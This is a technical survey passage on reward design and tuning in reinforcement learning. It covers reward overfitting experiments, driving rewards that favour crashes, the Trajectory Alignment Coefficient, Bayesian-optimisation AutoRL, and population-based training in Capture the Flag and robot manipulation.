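| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
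| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |

A reward that does better than another at γ = 0.99 has about an even chance of doing better at γ = 0.5.

Chance explains part of this. Each score was an average of ten runs, and Booth and colleagues didn't rank the rewards twice in the same context to check how well the rankings agree. One retest suggests the noise was large. The reward in the DDQN row above averaged 46 steps in its first ten runs but 28 in the next 30. Some of that drop is expected when researchers retest the most extreme result. The noise also means that the true correlations are probably higher than the measured ones.

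The experiment also covered just one small gridworld, with three discount factors, two learning rates and four algorithms. On the other hand, its rewards contain no term for the agent's position, which leaves less room for shaping than most tasks offer. From their results, Booth and colleagues suggest that automated searches should tune the reward and the other choices together. At the time, such searches usually fixed the reward first and tuned the rest afterwards.

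### Why the settings matter

Booth and colleagues guess that large rewards combined with a high learning rate might keep an agent from settling on a policy in the time available, but they say little else about the causes. One of their experts said "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important", which is roughly what is commonly known. The algorithms' update rules give a more exact explanation.

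**Reward magnitude and learning rate.** Each correction to a value estimate is the learning rate times an error, and the error grows with the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 100, a neural network trained by plain gradient descent makes much larger corrections, as if someone had raised the learning rate. Many optimisers rescale the corrections to a standard size, but then the network needs far more of them to reach values 100 times as large. One expert's rewards fit this pattern. With DDQN, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] scored 27.6 steps per episode and [−5, 15, 5, 100] scored 0.2. Dividing the second reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first, so its size probably caused most of the difference in score.

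In a table whose entries all start at zero, by contrast, multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every entry by 100 throughout training, and the agent acts exactly as before. The learning rate must therefore have affected the Q-learning agents in another way, and a likely explanation is that thirst is random. Each entry in the table is a running average over roughly the last 20 experiences at a learning rate of 0.05, but only the last four at 0.25. If thirst changes the reward a lot, an average over four experiences fluctuates widely. Booth and colleagues retested three rewards because performance with them fell so much at the higher rate, and all three had a gap of at least 0.4 between their two numbers for a hungry agent. The three best rewards at that rate had a gap of 0.05 or less. These results are consistent with the explanation, but six rewards are too few to prove it.

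With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so an agent looks ahead roughly that many steps. This horizon is about 100 steps at γ = 0.99, 5 at γ = 0.8 and 2 at γ = 0.5. On the six-by-six grid, food and water are between 5 and 16 steps apart.

This probably explains why [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] collapsed at γ = 0.5. Under this reward, a hungry agent loses an extra 0.05 per step once it has drunk, and it recovers that loss only by eating. If the food is five steps away, the extra loss on the walk totals 0.097 at γ = 0.5. A meal at that distance is discounted to 1/32 of its value, so all the meals after the walk add only about 0.03. The best policy is to stay thirsty and never eat. At γ = 0.99, the meals are worth far more than the loss on the walk.

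A long horizon can also slow learning. Under [−1.0, −1.0, −1.0, 0.1], an agent that is never both fed and free of thirst gets −1 at every step, for a discounted return of −100 at γ = 0.99 and −5 at γ = 0.8. If the table starts near zero, its entries must fall about 20 times as far at γ = 0.99 before they are accurate, and until then every untried action looks better than it is. In the retests of discount factors, all five rewards that did badly at γ = 0.99 and better at a lower γ gave −0.5 or −1 for being hungry and thirsty.

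**Reward scale and the entropy bonus.** In SAC, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the temperature of the entropy bonus. SAC aims to choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are two actions whose values differ by 1, and $T$ is 1. The agent then takes the better action 73% of the time. Multiplying the reward by 5 raises this to 99%, and the agent nearly stops exploring. Dividing the original reward by 10 lowers it to 52%, and the agent acts almost at random. Raising a single large reward weight can also reduce exploration, because it makes the values differ by more. Later versions of SAC adjust the temperature during training to hold the randomness at a chosen level, which makes the agent's behavior depend much less on the reward scale.

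**PPO and normalised advantages.** The *advantage* of an action in PPO is how much better it turned out than expected. Most implementations subtract the average advantage of the batch and divide by the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}(A)}{\text{std}(A)}$$

If a designer multiplies the reward by ten, every advantage and the standard deviation also grow tenfold, so the normalised advantages stay the same. Changing the ratio between reward weights can change them. Suppose that firing a lander's side engine gains 1 for progress and loses 0.5 for tilt, while doing nothing scores 0. With both weights at 1, the advantages are 0.5 and 0, which normalise to +1 and −1. With both weights at 10, they are 5 and 0, which normalise to the same values. If only the tilt weight rises, to 3, they are −0.5 and 0, which normalise to −1 and +1, and PPO learns to favour doing nothing over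 firing the engine.

Even the scale of the rewards does not cancel completely, because PPO also learns to estimate how much reward to expect in each state, usually from the unnormalised rewards. Very large or very small rewards can still make that learning slow or unstable.

### Thirty experts and one hour

Booth and colleagues also studied whether people who tune rewards by hand run into the same trouble. They recruited 30 participants, mostly doctoral students, from four American research universities. All had taken an in-depth course in reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could for Hungry Thirsty, choosing the reward, algorithm and hyperparameters and thinking aloud as they worked. The first 12 struggled with the six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one. Participants whose agents finished in the top ten received a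 $10 bonus.

To check the submitted rewards, the researchers directly calculated the best policy for each one, using the participant's own discount factor. For 16 of the 30 (53%), the best policy fell short of the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Eleven of these 16 rewards were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, so a designer who had watched only these easier episodes would have seen nothing wrong.

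The figure for overfitting is 68%, or 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. The researchers tested every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C instead of the participant's own algorithm. They called the final choice overfit if a rejected reward beat it by 20,000 steps without hunger, or 4 per episode, with any of the three algorithms. This figure needs more caution because, with several rewards and three algorithms to compare, some gaps of this size could arise by chance. An alternative measure in the appendix averages over the three algorithms first and gives 11 of 24, or 46%. By either measure, many experts had tried and rejected a reward that did better with standard algorithms than the one they submitted.

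Most of the incorrect rewards came from participants rating how good each situation was and using the ratings as rewards, which 83% of participants did. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that quenching thirst was better than sating hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst, and submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. This is a sensible ranking of single moments, but the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, and an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step.

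The agent could instead walk to food nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. Each meal earns 0.7 more than standing at the water, and each thirsty step on the way back earns 1.3 less. The return journey alone loses 11.7 compared with staying put, so the agent would need 17 meals to make up for it. Thirst arrives after about ten steps on average, so the agent earns more by staying at the water and drinking for ever. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state.

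Nearly everyone (97%) added shaping, although all the available algorithms could learn the task without it. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners from two companies and two universities, 22 (92%) had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward. When an agent's performance stalled, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters (respondents could give both answers). In effect, practitioners were already searching over rewards and hyperparameters together, but unsystematically.

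### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Driving researchers also usually design rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues had already warned in their review that a reward tuned by watching one algorithm might fit only that algorithm and the length of its training runs. For nine published rewards, they could calculate the return for a drive in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and for one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return, a flaw that tuning had missed.

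They then asked how many crashes each reward would tolerate before staying parked became the better choice. If $p$ is the share of drives that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

None of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest would accept a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they do. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

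Designers have a practical reason to set a low penalty for crashing. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. A designer who tunes the penalty by watching agents train will tend to lower it until the current agent drives, which fits the penalty to that agent's skill and training time. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

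### Checking a reward without training an agent

Overfitting shows up only when agents train. But whether a reward's best policy in Hungry Thirsty was the task didn't depend on the learning algorithm, so a designer could in principle find the incorrect rewards before any training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task says which of two trajectories is better, for a number of pairs. The designer calculates the discounted return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and counts how often the two orders agree:

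$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The measure is the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

Their example is a driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the other time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

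Computing the score doesn't involve training an agent, so it can't favour one algorithm over another. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that, for tasks that never end, multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the score, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions. The score is therefore a fair test of whether a reward describes the task, but it doesn't measure how easily an agent will learn. For example, [0, 0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 100, 100] get the same score but could behave very differently with SAC or DDQN.

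The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, again with Hungry Thirsty. Each participant saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, presented as an expert's, and chose between two rewards in a series of rounds. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. The researchers determined which reward was better by averaging results over three algorithms and 18 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, to guard against the overfitting that Booth and colleagues had found. The test favoured the coefficient, however, because the expert's ranking came from the task metric, which was also the measure of success, and a real expert would be less consistent.

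Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to set all eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of landing videos, and participants saw 15 of them. All participants could see the return their current weights gave each landing, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained SAC agents on each final reward with five seeds and counted landings on the pad.

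Rewards from the group with the coefficient led to success in 63% of landings, against 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). The group with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower and changed their weights 44 times on average, against 50. With so few people, one person can shift the average a lot. In the group without the coefficient, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 among five people are possible only if one person's reward landed the craft practically every time and the other four practically never did. The lander's default reward succeeded every time, so even the participants with the coefficient fell well short of what the task allows.

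To save this labour, the researchers turned the coefficient into a training objective for the reward itself. Counting agreements gives a computer no direction in which to adjust the weights, so their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth curve:

$$\tilde\sigma_{TAC} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\kappa\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and κ sets how steep the curve is. The curve flattens at both ends, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has little effect on the reward's weights. Under cross-entropy, the usual objective for learning a reward from preferences, such a pair still has a large effect on them, which is a problem if the person made a mistake.

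On the lander, rewards learned with Soft-TAC led to 70% success and those learned with cross-entropy to 50%, a difference that could be chance. The contrast was clearer in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the preferences were for faster laps and only the weight on progress along the track could change. Cross-entropy lowered this weight from the default of 1.0 to 0.5, and Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0. Laps averaged 278 seconds with the cross-entropy weight, 271 with the Soft-TAC weight and 276 with the default. Because the other weights stayed fixed, raising this one made progress more important relative to everything else. It also made the whole reward larger, and the agents learned by a variant of SAC, so some of the improvement may have come from less random driving.

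## Google's AutoRL: Bayesian search over reward weights

The practitioners who set the lander's reward weights by hand changed them dozens of times. Years earlier, a robotics group at Google had automated this work with an outer search that trained up to a thousand agents on different weights and kept the best one. The group called its method AutoRL, a name researchers now use for automated tuning of reinforcement learning in general.

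### Office robots: the reward first, then the network

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot to navigate offices using a laser scanner. One agent learned to drive to a goal a few metres away, and another to follow a long path marked by waypoints. The reward for driving to a goal had six terms: a constant for each step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and arrival.

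The search first tuned the reward weights while keeping the size of the neural networks fixed. It ranked agents by whether the robot reached its goal or, for path following, by the share of waypoints it reached. It then fixed the best reward and tried different layer sizes, ranking agents by their return. These returns were comparable because every agent had the same reward, but return was still a proxy for performance on the task.

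Chiang and colleagues split the search into two stages because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. Driving to a goal involved six reward weights and seven layer sizes. Trying every combination of five values for each would require training 5⁶ + 5⁷ = 93,750 agents in two stages, or 5¹³ (about 1.2 billion) in one. Their search sampled only a tiny part of this space, but training 1,000 agents still took 12 days.

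They compared the results with agents that used the same learning algorithm and hand-picked settings:

| Task | Measure | Hand-tuned | AutoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to a goal | Task metric in training | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Driving to a goal | Success in three new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |
| Following a path | Task metric in training | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Following a path | Success in three new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |

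The gains were much smaller in the new buildings than in training. The paper's headline improvements of 26% and 23% are over conventional planners that don't learn, so they don't measure the benefit of tuning.

The robots also differed in driving style, which the success rates don't measure. The hand-tuned robots kept switching between forward and reverse, which made them twirl along a longer route. Their scanner covered only 220 degrees, so they couldn't see what they were backing into. The AutoRL robots drove forward smoothly. On a real robot, the path-following agent completed an 80-metre route three times without a collision.

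The path-following scores in training should be read with some caution, because the search also chose how close the robot had to come to a waypoint to get credit for it, and the task metric uses the same distance. A larger distance could therefore raise the score without improving the driving.

### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next trial

Chiang and colleagues chose new weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards those that scored well. The group's next project used *Bayesian optimisation*, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the weights. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation usually needs fewer trials than CMA-ES and similar methods. It needs more computation between trials,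 so it is most useful when each trial itself takes a lot of computation, as training an agent does.

The usual model is a *Gaussian process*. It assumes that similar weights produce similar scores, and for any untried weight $w$ it gives a predicted score $\mu(w)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(w)$, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. A simple rule for choosing the next trial is the *upper confidence bound*:

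$$w_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_w\; \mu(w) + \beta\,\sigma(w)$$

The search can pick a weight because the model predicts a good score for it or because that prediction is uncertain. The constant β sets how much the uncertainty counts. Researchers call this approach a Gaussian-process bandit, after the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more.

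Suppose a designer wants to set the weight on a walking robot's energy penalty somewhere between 0 and 1, and judges each trained robot by the distance it walks. Before any trials, the model expects 10 metres with a standard deviation of 4. It assumes that the scores at two weights a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of $e^{-d^2/0.08}$, which is 0.61 for weights 0.2 apart and 0.14 for weights 0.4 apart. The designer trains one robot at a weight of 0.1, which walks 8 metres, and one at 0.5, which walks 14. With β = 2 and no noise, the model gives:

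| Weight | Predicted distance (m) | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Upper bound after a trial at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.7 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 18.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 15.1 |

The next trial is at 0.7, which has the highest upper bound even though 0.5 has the highest prediction. The robot in that trial walks only 11 metres. The designer adds the result to the data and updates the model, which lowers the prediction for 0.9 as well because it is close to 0.7. The highest upper bound is now at 0.3, so the next trial is there. The search continues this way until the budget runs out.

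The same calculation works for several weights at once, with $d$ as the distance between two sets of weights. A noise term accounts for the randomness of training, so the model's predictions remain somewhat uncertain even for weights the search has already tried.

### Tuning the reward or the hyperparameters

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied this search to four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Ant, Walker and Humanoid, a body has to move forwards, and in Humanoid Standup, a human-like body has to get up from the ground. The reward terms were speed or height, a penalty for effort, a penalty for hard impacts (except in Walker), and a bonus for staying alive.

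The study compared three ways of setting up SAC and PPO. One used the standard reward and default hyperparameters, which other researchers had tuned by hand. Another searched over hyperparameters such as the learning rate and discount factor. The third searched over the reward weights and kept the default hyperparameters. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents on 100 workers, starting with 100 random choices. Each time an agent finished training, the search updated its model and started another agent.

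Faust and colleagues ran the comparison with two criteria for picking the best agent. One was a simple task metric, either distance travelled or, for Standup, height reached. The other was the return under the standard reward with its original weights.

In the best-known result, for SAC on Humanoid, the agent from the reward search travelled almost six times as far as the agent from the hyperparameter search, a gain of 489%. Such a percentage depends heavily on the baseline, since going from 2 metres to 11.8 would also be a gain of 489%. SAC agents gained much less on the simpler tasks. With PPO, reward tuning beat hyperparameter tuning on Walker and Humanoid but not on Ant or Standup. Faust and colleagues also report a 64% gain on Humanoid, apparently with PPO.

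Reward tuning also produced more good agents within the same budget. This result depends on the ranges searched, so it doesn't show that rewards matter more than hyperparameters in general. A wide range of learning rates, for example, can include many that ruin training.

The best weights for Humanoid, judged by distance, differed greatly between the two algorithms:

| Reward term | Weight with SAC | Weight with PPO |
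|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Effort penalty | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Impact penalty | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Staying alive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The weight on speed was 2.7 times the weight on impacts with SAC, but less than a quarter of it with PPO. This difference could be reward overfitting of the kind found in Hungry Thirsty, or quite different sets of weights may work about equally well. The study didn't train each algorithm with the other's weights, which would have helped to show which explanation is right.

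### The robot that stood up and fell down

As expected, agents selected on the standard reward scored highest on that reward in 13 of 16 conditions. But videos of Humanoid Standup showed a problem that was not visible in the scores. The SAC agent selected on the standard reward jumped up, fell down and started again, while the one selected on height rose steadily.

The steady robot didn't do the task either, because it stopped just above a kneeling position. Only the looping robot ever stood up fully. If the intended goal was to stand up and stay up, the agents chosen using the two selection measures both failed.

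The standard return adds up rewards over the whole episode, which probably explains the loop. Faust and colleagues put full standing height at about 1.4 metres, and many of their agents got stuck at around 0.75 metres or lower. A robot that spent half its time at 1.4 metres and half on the floor at 0.2 would average 0.8 metres. If the other reward terms were equal, it would score slightly higher than one that crouched at 0.75 metres throughout. The lowest height over the last few seconds would better measure whether a robot stays up, and the looping robot would score badly on it.

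Faust and colleagues had good reason to measure height instead of counting the robots that stood up. Few agents ever reached 1.4 metres, so a yes-or-no metric would have given a robot on one knee the same score as one that never left the floor. Height gave the search a useful signal, but it also favoured a stable crouch over an attempt to stand that ended in a fall.

### The missing combination

Neither project searched over rewards and hyperparameters together. The MuJoCo study covers three of the four possible combinations:

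| | Default hyperparameters | Tuned hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard reward weights** | Hand-tuned baseline | Hyperparameter search |
| **Tuned reward weights** | Reward search | Not tried |

The results therefore can't show how much a joint search would gain. The 489% might be most of the available improvement, or the tuned reward might do much better with another learning rate. Adding the gains from the two searches wouldn't give the joint gain either, since both might fix the same problem.

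Tuning the reward first and the network second, as Chiang and colleagues did, can also miss the best combination. Suppose reward A gets the robot to its goal 70% of the time with a small network and 75% with a large one, while reward B manages 60% and 90%. A search that starts with the small network will choose A, then reach 75% by switching to the large network. It will never train B with the large network, which would have reached 90%.

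A joint search could find that combination, but it would have to spread the same number of trials over more settings. With few trials, it could do worse than the two-stage search. Dierkes and colleagues later tested joint search using a different optimiser, DEHB.

### Bayesian tuning in 2025 and 2026

Bayesian optimisation is now routine. According to Stenger and colleagues, Google's Vizier, the service behind both AutoRL projects, has tuned parameters for more than 70 million problems. In newer work on rewards, Bayesian optimisation often sets the numbers in a formula that a language model has written.

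Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, tested this division of labour on 35 simulated robot tasks. They compared it with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model both writes the reward terms and chooses their weights. On 20 tasks with two robotic hands, agents succeeded 67.5% of the time with the new method and 46.6% with Eureka, given the same number of simulations. Agents trained on rewards written by human experts succeeded 45.9% of the time.

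Yang and colleagues also replaced Bayesian optimisation with a separate step in which the language model chose the weights, and the results got worse. Eureka's runs suggest that language models are poor at choosing weights. In three quarters of the cases where Eureka's rewards deteriorated during the search, the language model had changed only the weights, and on one task it kept cycling through the same few values. Yang and colleagues kept the learning algorithm's hyperparameters fixed, so their study, like the one from 2019, did not test tuning reward weights and hyperparameters together.

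*Beyond Pixels* (2026) also has a language model propose the form of a robot's reward, then tunes its numerical values using Bayesian optimisation with an upper confidence bound. The search starts from the language model's own values, which are plausible. In language-model training, *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to tune the weights that set how much reward each token (piece of text) receives.

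Faust and colleagues left it to future work to search over several objectives without first adding them into one score. Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) take up this problem for industrial control in *Sample-Efficient Pareto Front Modeling for Energy-Aware Reinforcement Learning Using Bayesian Optimization*. They model the *Pareto front* between performance and energy use, which is the set of results where improving one would make the other worse. A designer can then see how much performance they would lose by saving energy before choosing a reward weight.

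There are also alternatives to Bayesian optimisation. *Automatic Reward Shaping* (2025) adjusts the weights with gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight, and adds some exploration. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) has an AI agent search over reward code, an approach that belongs with Eureka's successors.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that tuning the weights can't always fix a poor set of reward terms. The researchers started with rewards that a language model had written for a racing game and that had produced poor drivers. They adjusted the weights until the rewards' scores on recorded driving closely matched those of a successful reward, then trained new agents on them.

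Lucky training runs are another problem. AutoRL keeps the best trained policy, so a lucky run is still useful, but the same weights may not produce another good agent. In *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026) studied this variation between runs for hyperparameters by training 512 configurations 50 times each on 19 combinations of algorithm and task. Their search method models both the average score and how much it varies between runs. It trains each configuration at least twice, and up to 20 times if it still looks promising.

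They ranked four search methods by average score minus a penalty for variation. Their method had an average rank of 1.79, and a standard Gaussian-process bandit came last with 3.42. This measure put the bandit at a disadvantage because the bandit looks only for a high average. However, for someone who will train the agent again, a configuration that works every time can be more useful than one with a slightly higher average.

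## Capture the Flag: populations that tune rewards and hyperparameters during training

*Population-based training* changes each agent's configuration while it is still learning, whereas Google's AutoRL trained each agent on one configuration from start to finish, then discarded nearly all of the agents. A group of agents trains in parallel, and the weaker ones periodically copy the stronger ones and continue with slightly altered settings. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, used this method to train DeepMind's agents for Capture the Flag, a team game within the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent had its own reward weights and hyperparameters, and settings spread through the population if the agents that had them won matches.

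### Thirteen events and one result

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. An agent sees only the pixels on its screen and acts 15 times a second, or 4,500 times in a match. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) reported in their preprint, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, that agents rewarded only for the result of the match learned nothing.

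The game also registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. Quake has its own points for these events, which some of DeepMind's comparison agents used as their reward. The main agents each had 13 weights of their own. These are some of the events:

| Event | Quake's points | Sign of the agents' own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 | + |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
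| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| Picking up the flag | 1 | + |
| Being tagged | 0 | − |
| Opponents capture the flag | 0 | − |

The researchers chose the sign of each reward weight, and each agent started with weights of random size between 0.1 and 10. Later changes raised or lowered a weight by 20%, so a bonus could never become a penalty.

Training had two objectives, one for the inner loop and one for the outer loop:

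$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}(\text{the team of agent } p \text{ wins})$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$, and $w_p(\rho_t)$ is agent $p$'s weight for that event. The discount factor γ stayed at 0.99 for every agent, so a capture 20 seconds away was discounted to about 5% of its value, and a win at the end of the match was worth almost nothing at the start. Most of the learning therefore had to come from rewards for nearer events.

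As with the lander, returns counted in different weights can't be compared, so the outer loop ranked agents by how often they won.

### A round with four agents

In population-based training, agents train in parallel, each with its own settings (reward weights and hyperparameters). The procedure repeatedly compares the agents on a common score. After each comparison, a weak agent copies the neural network and settings of a strong one and changes some of the copied settings at random before training continues.

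Suppose four agents have each played 1,000 matches, and the rule is that the worst agent copies the best and changes each setting by 20%:

| Agent | Pick-up weight | Learning rate | Matches won | Next pick-up weight | Next learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0003 | 62% | 1.0 | 0.0003 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.0001 | 55% | 4.0 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0010 | 48% | 0.5 | 0.0010 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.0030 | 35% | 1.2 | 0.00024 |

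D now plays as well as A because it has A's network, but from now on it learns with a larger bonus for picking up the flag and a lower learning rate. If D is ahead of A after the next 1,000 matches, other agents may copy D. A search that started every trial from scratch would have had to train D for 1,000 matches to reach this point.

DeepMind's population had 30 agents, which played with and against each other in teams of two. The procedure kept an Elo rating for each agent, a measure of skill that comes from chess, and used it to estimate how often two copies of agent $i$ would beat two copies of agent $j$:

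$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2(\psi_i - \psi_j)/400}}$$

where ψ is an agent's rating. The preprint words the copying rule loosely, but it seems to mean that the weaker agent copied the stronger one if the stronger one's estimated chance of winning was at least 70%. A gap of 74 rating points is enough for that.

Each copied setting then had a 5% chance of changing, so about half of all copies kept all 13 reward weights unchanged. After each copy, the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again, which limited it to about 450 changes in the 450,000 games of training. The population also tuned the learning rate, the size of the entropy bonus, the weights on side tasks that helped the network interpret the screen, and how often a slow part of the agent's memory updated.

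### What the evolved rewards added

DeepMind trained simpler versions of the agent to measure what each part contributed. The clearest numbers come from a test called fetch, in which two copies of an agent collect flags on an unfamiliar map without opponents. None of the versions below had trained on this variant of the game:

| Version | Hyperparameters | Reward weights | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|
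| Single agent playing against itself | Fixed | Quake's points | 9 |
| Population | Evolved | Quake's points | 14 |
| Population | Evolved | Evolved | 23 |
| Population, with two-speed memory | Evolved | Evolved | 37 |

The second and third versions differ only in their rewards, so evolving the rewards raised the score by 64%. Part of this gain may come from rewarding more events. Quake's points ignore seven of the 13 events, including captures by the other team, while the evolved weights started with a bonus or penalty for all 13. Quake's points were also a scoring system for human players that nobody had tuned for training.

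The step from 9 to 14 flags is harder to interpret because the population introduced both evolved hyperparameters and more varied partners and opponents. The results show that evolving the rewards helped when the hyperparameters were evolving too. But DeepMind didn't train a version with evolved rewards and fixed hyperparameters, so the results can't show whether the benefit of evolving one depended on evolving the other.

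A win rate within the population only measures how an agent compares with the others, so DeepMind also ran a tournament with 40 human players. Pairs of the full agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than pairs of humans. The agents had faster reactions, but in a further test against agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, strong human players still won only 21% of their matches (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*).

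Winning is close to the intended goal in a game, so the outer loop had little room for reward hacking. The agents still had a weakness that didn't show in their win rate. Two professional games testers practised for six hours on one complex map, studied the agents' preferred routes, and learned to win consistently by avoiding them. On randomly generated maps, they won only a quarter of their games.

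### Rewards that change with skill

As the agents improved, the evolved weight on picking up the opponents' flag fell from its high early value, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their own base towards the end of training, which Jaderberg and colleagues connect with the larger penalty.

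A fixed configuration can't adapt as an agent improves. A beginner rarely carries a flag all the way home but sometimes runs into one, so a bonus for picking up flags gives it something to learn from. For a skilled player, the same bonus can make it worth leaving the base undefended to grab another flag. A designer who chooses one weight for all of training must compromise between these stages, whereas a schedule can start with the weight that suits a beginner and end with the one that suits an expert.

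The same applies to hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which can start high and fall as the policy improves.

The Capture the Flag experiments don't measure how much changing the reward weights during training contributed. DeepMind could have trained new agents with the final weights from the first game, which would have separated the benefit of good weights from the benefit of changing them. The agents' opponents also improved throughout training, which alone could have made defence more useful.

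### Robot hands and arms

Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, applied population-based training to a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand, and to a pair of such arms. In the hardest task, reorientation, the robot had to pick up a block and move it to one target position and angle after another. The learning algorithm was PPO, and the reward had four parts:

$$r = r_{\text{reach}} + r_{\text{pick}} + r_{\text{targ}} - r_{\text{vel}}, \qquad r_{\text{reach}} = \alpha_{\text{reach}} \max(d_{\text{closest}} - d,\, 0)$$

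The first part rewards the hand for approaching the block, the second for lifting it and the third for bringing it to the target. The last part penalizes fast joint movements. In the formula for reaching, $d$ is the distance between hand and block, and $d_{\text{closest}}$ is the smallest distance so far in the attempt. The hand earns this reward only when $d$ falls below $d_{\text{closest}}$, so the robot can't collect extra reward by moving back and forth in the kind of loop that trapped the bicycle.

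The task metric was the number of targets the robot reached in a row, up to 50. Agents almost never hit a target to within 1 cm at the start, so the required precision began at 7.5 cm and tightened as each agent improved. This made the raw count unfair, because agents with looser targets could score higher. The researchers therefore selected agents on a combined score:

$$r_{\text{meta}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon^*} + 0.01\,N & \text{if } \varepsilon > \varepsilon^* \\[2mm] 1 + N & \text{if } \varepsilon = \varepsilon^* \end{cases}$$

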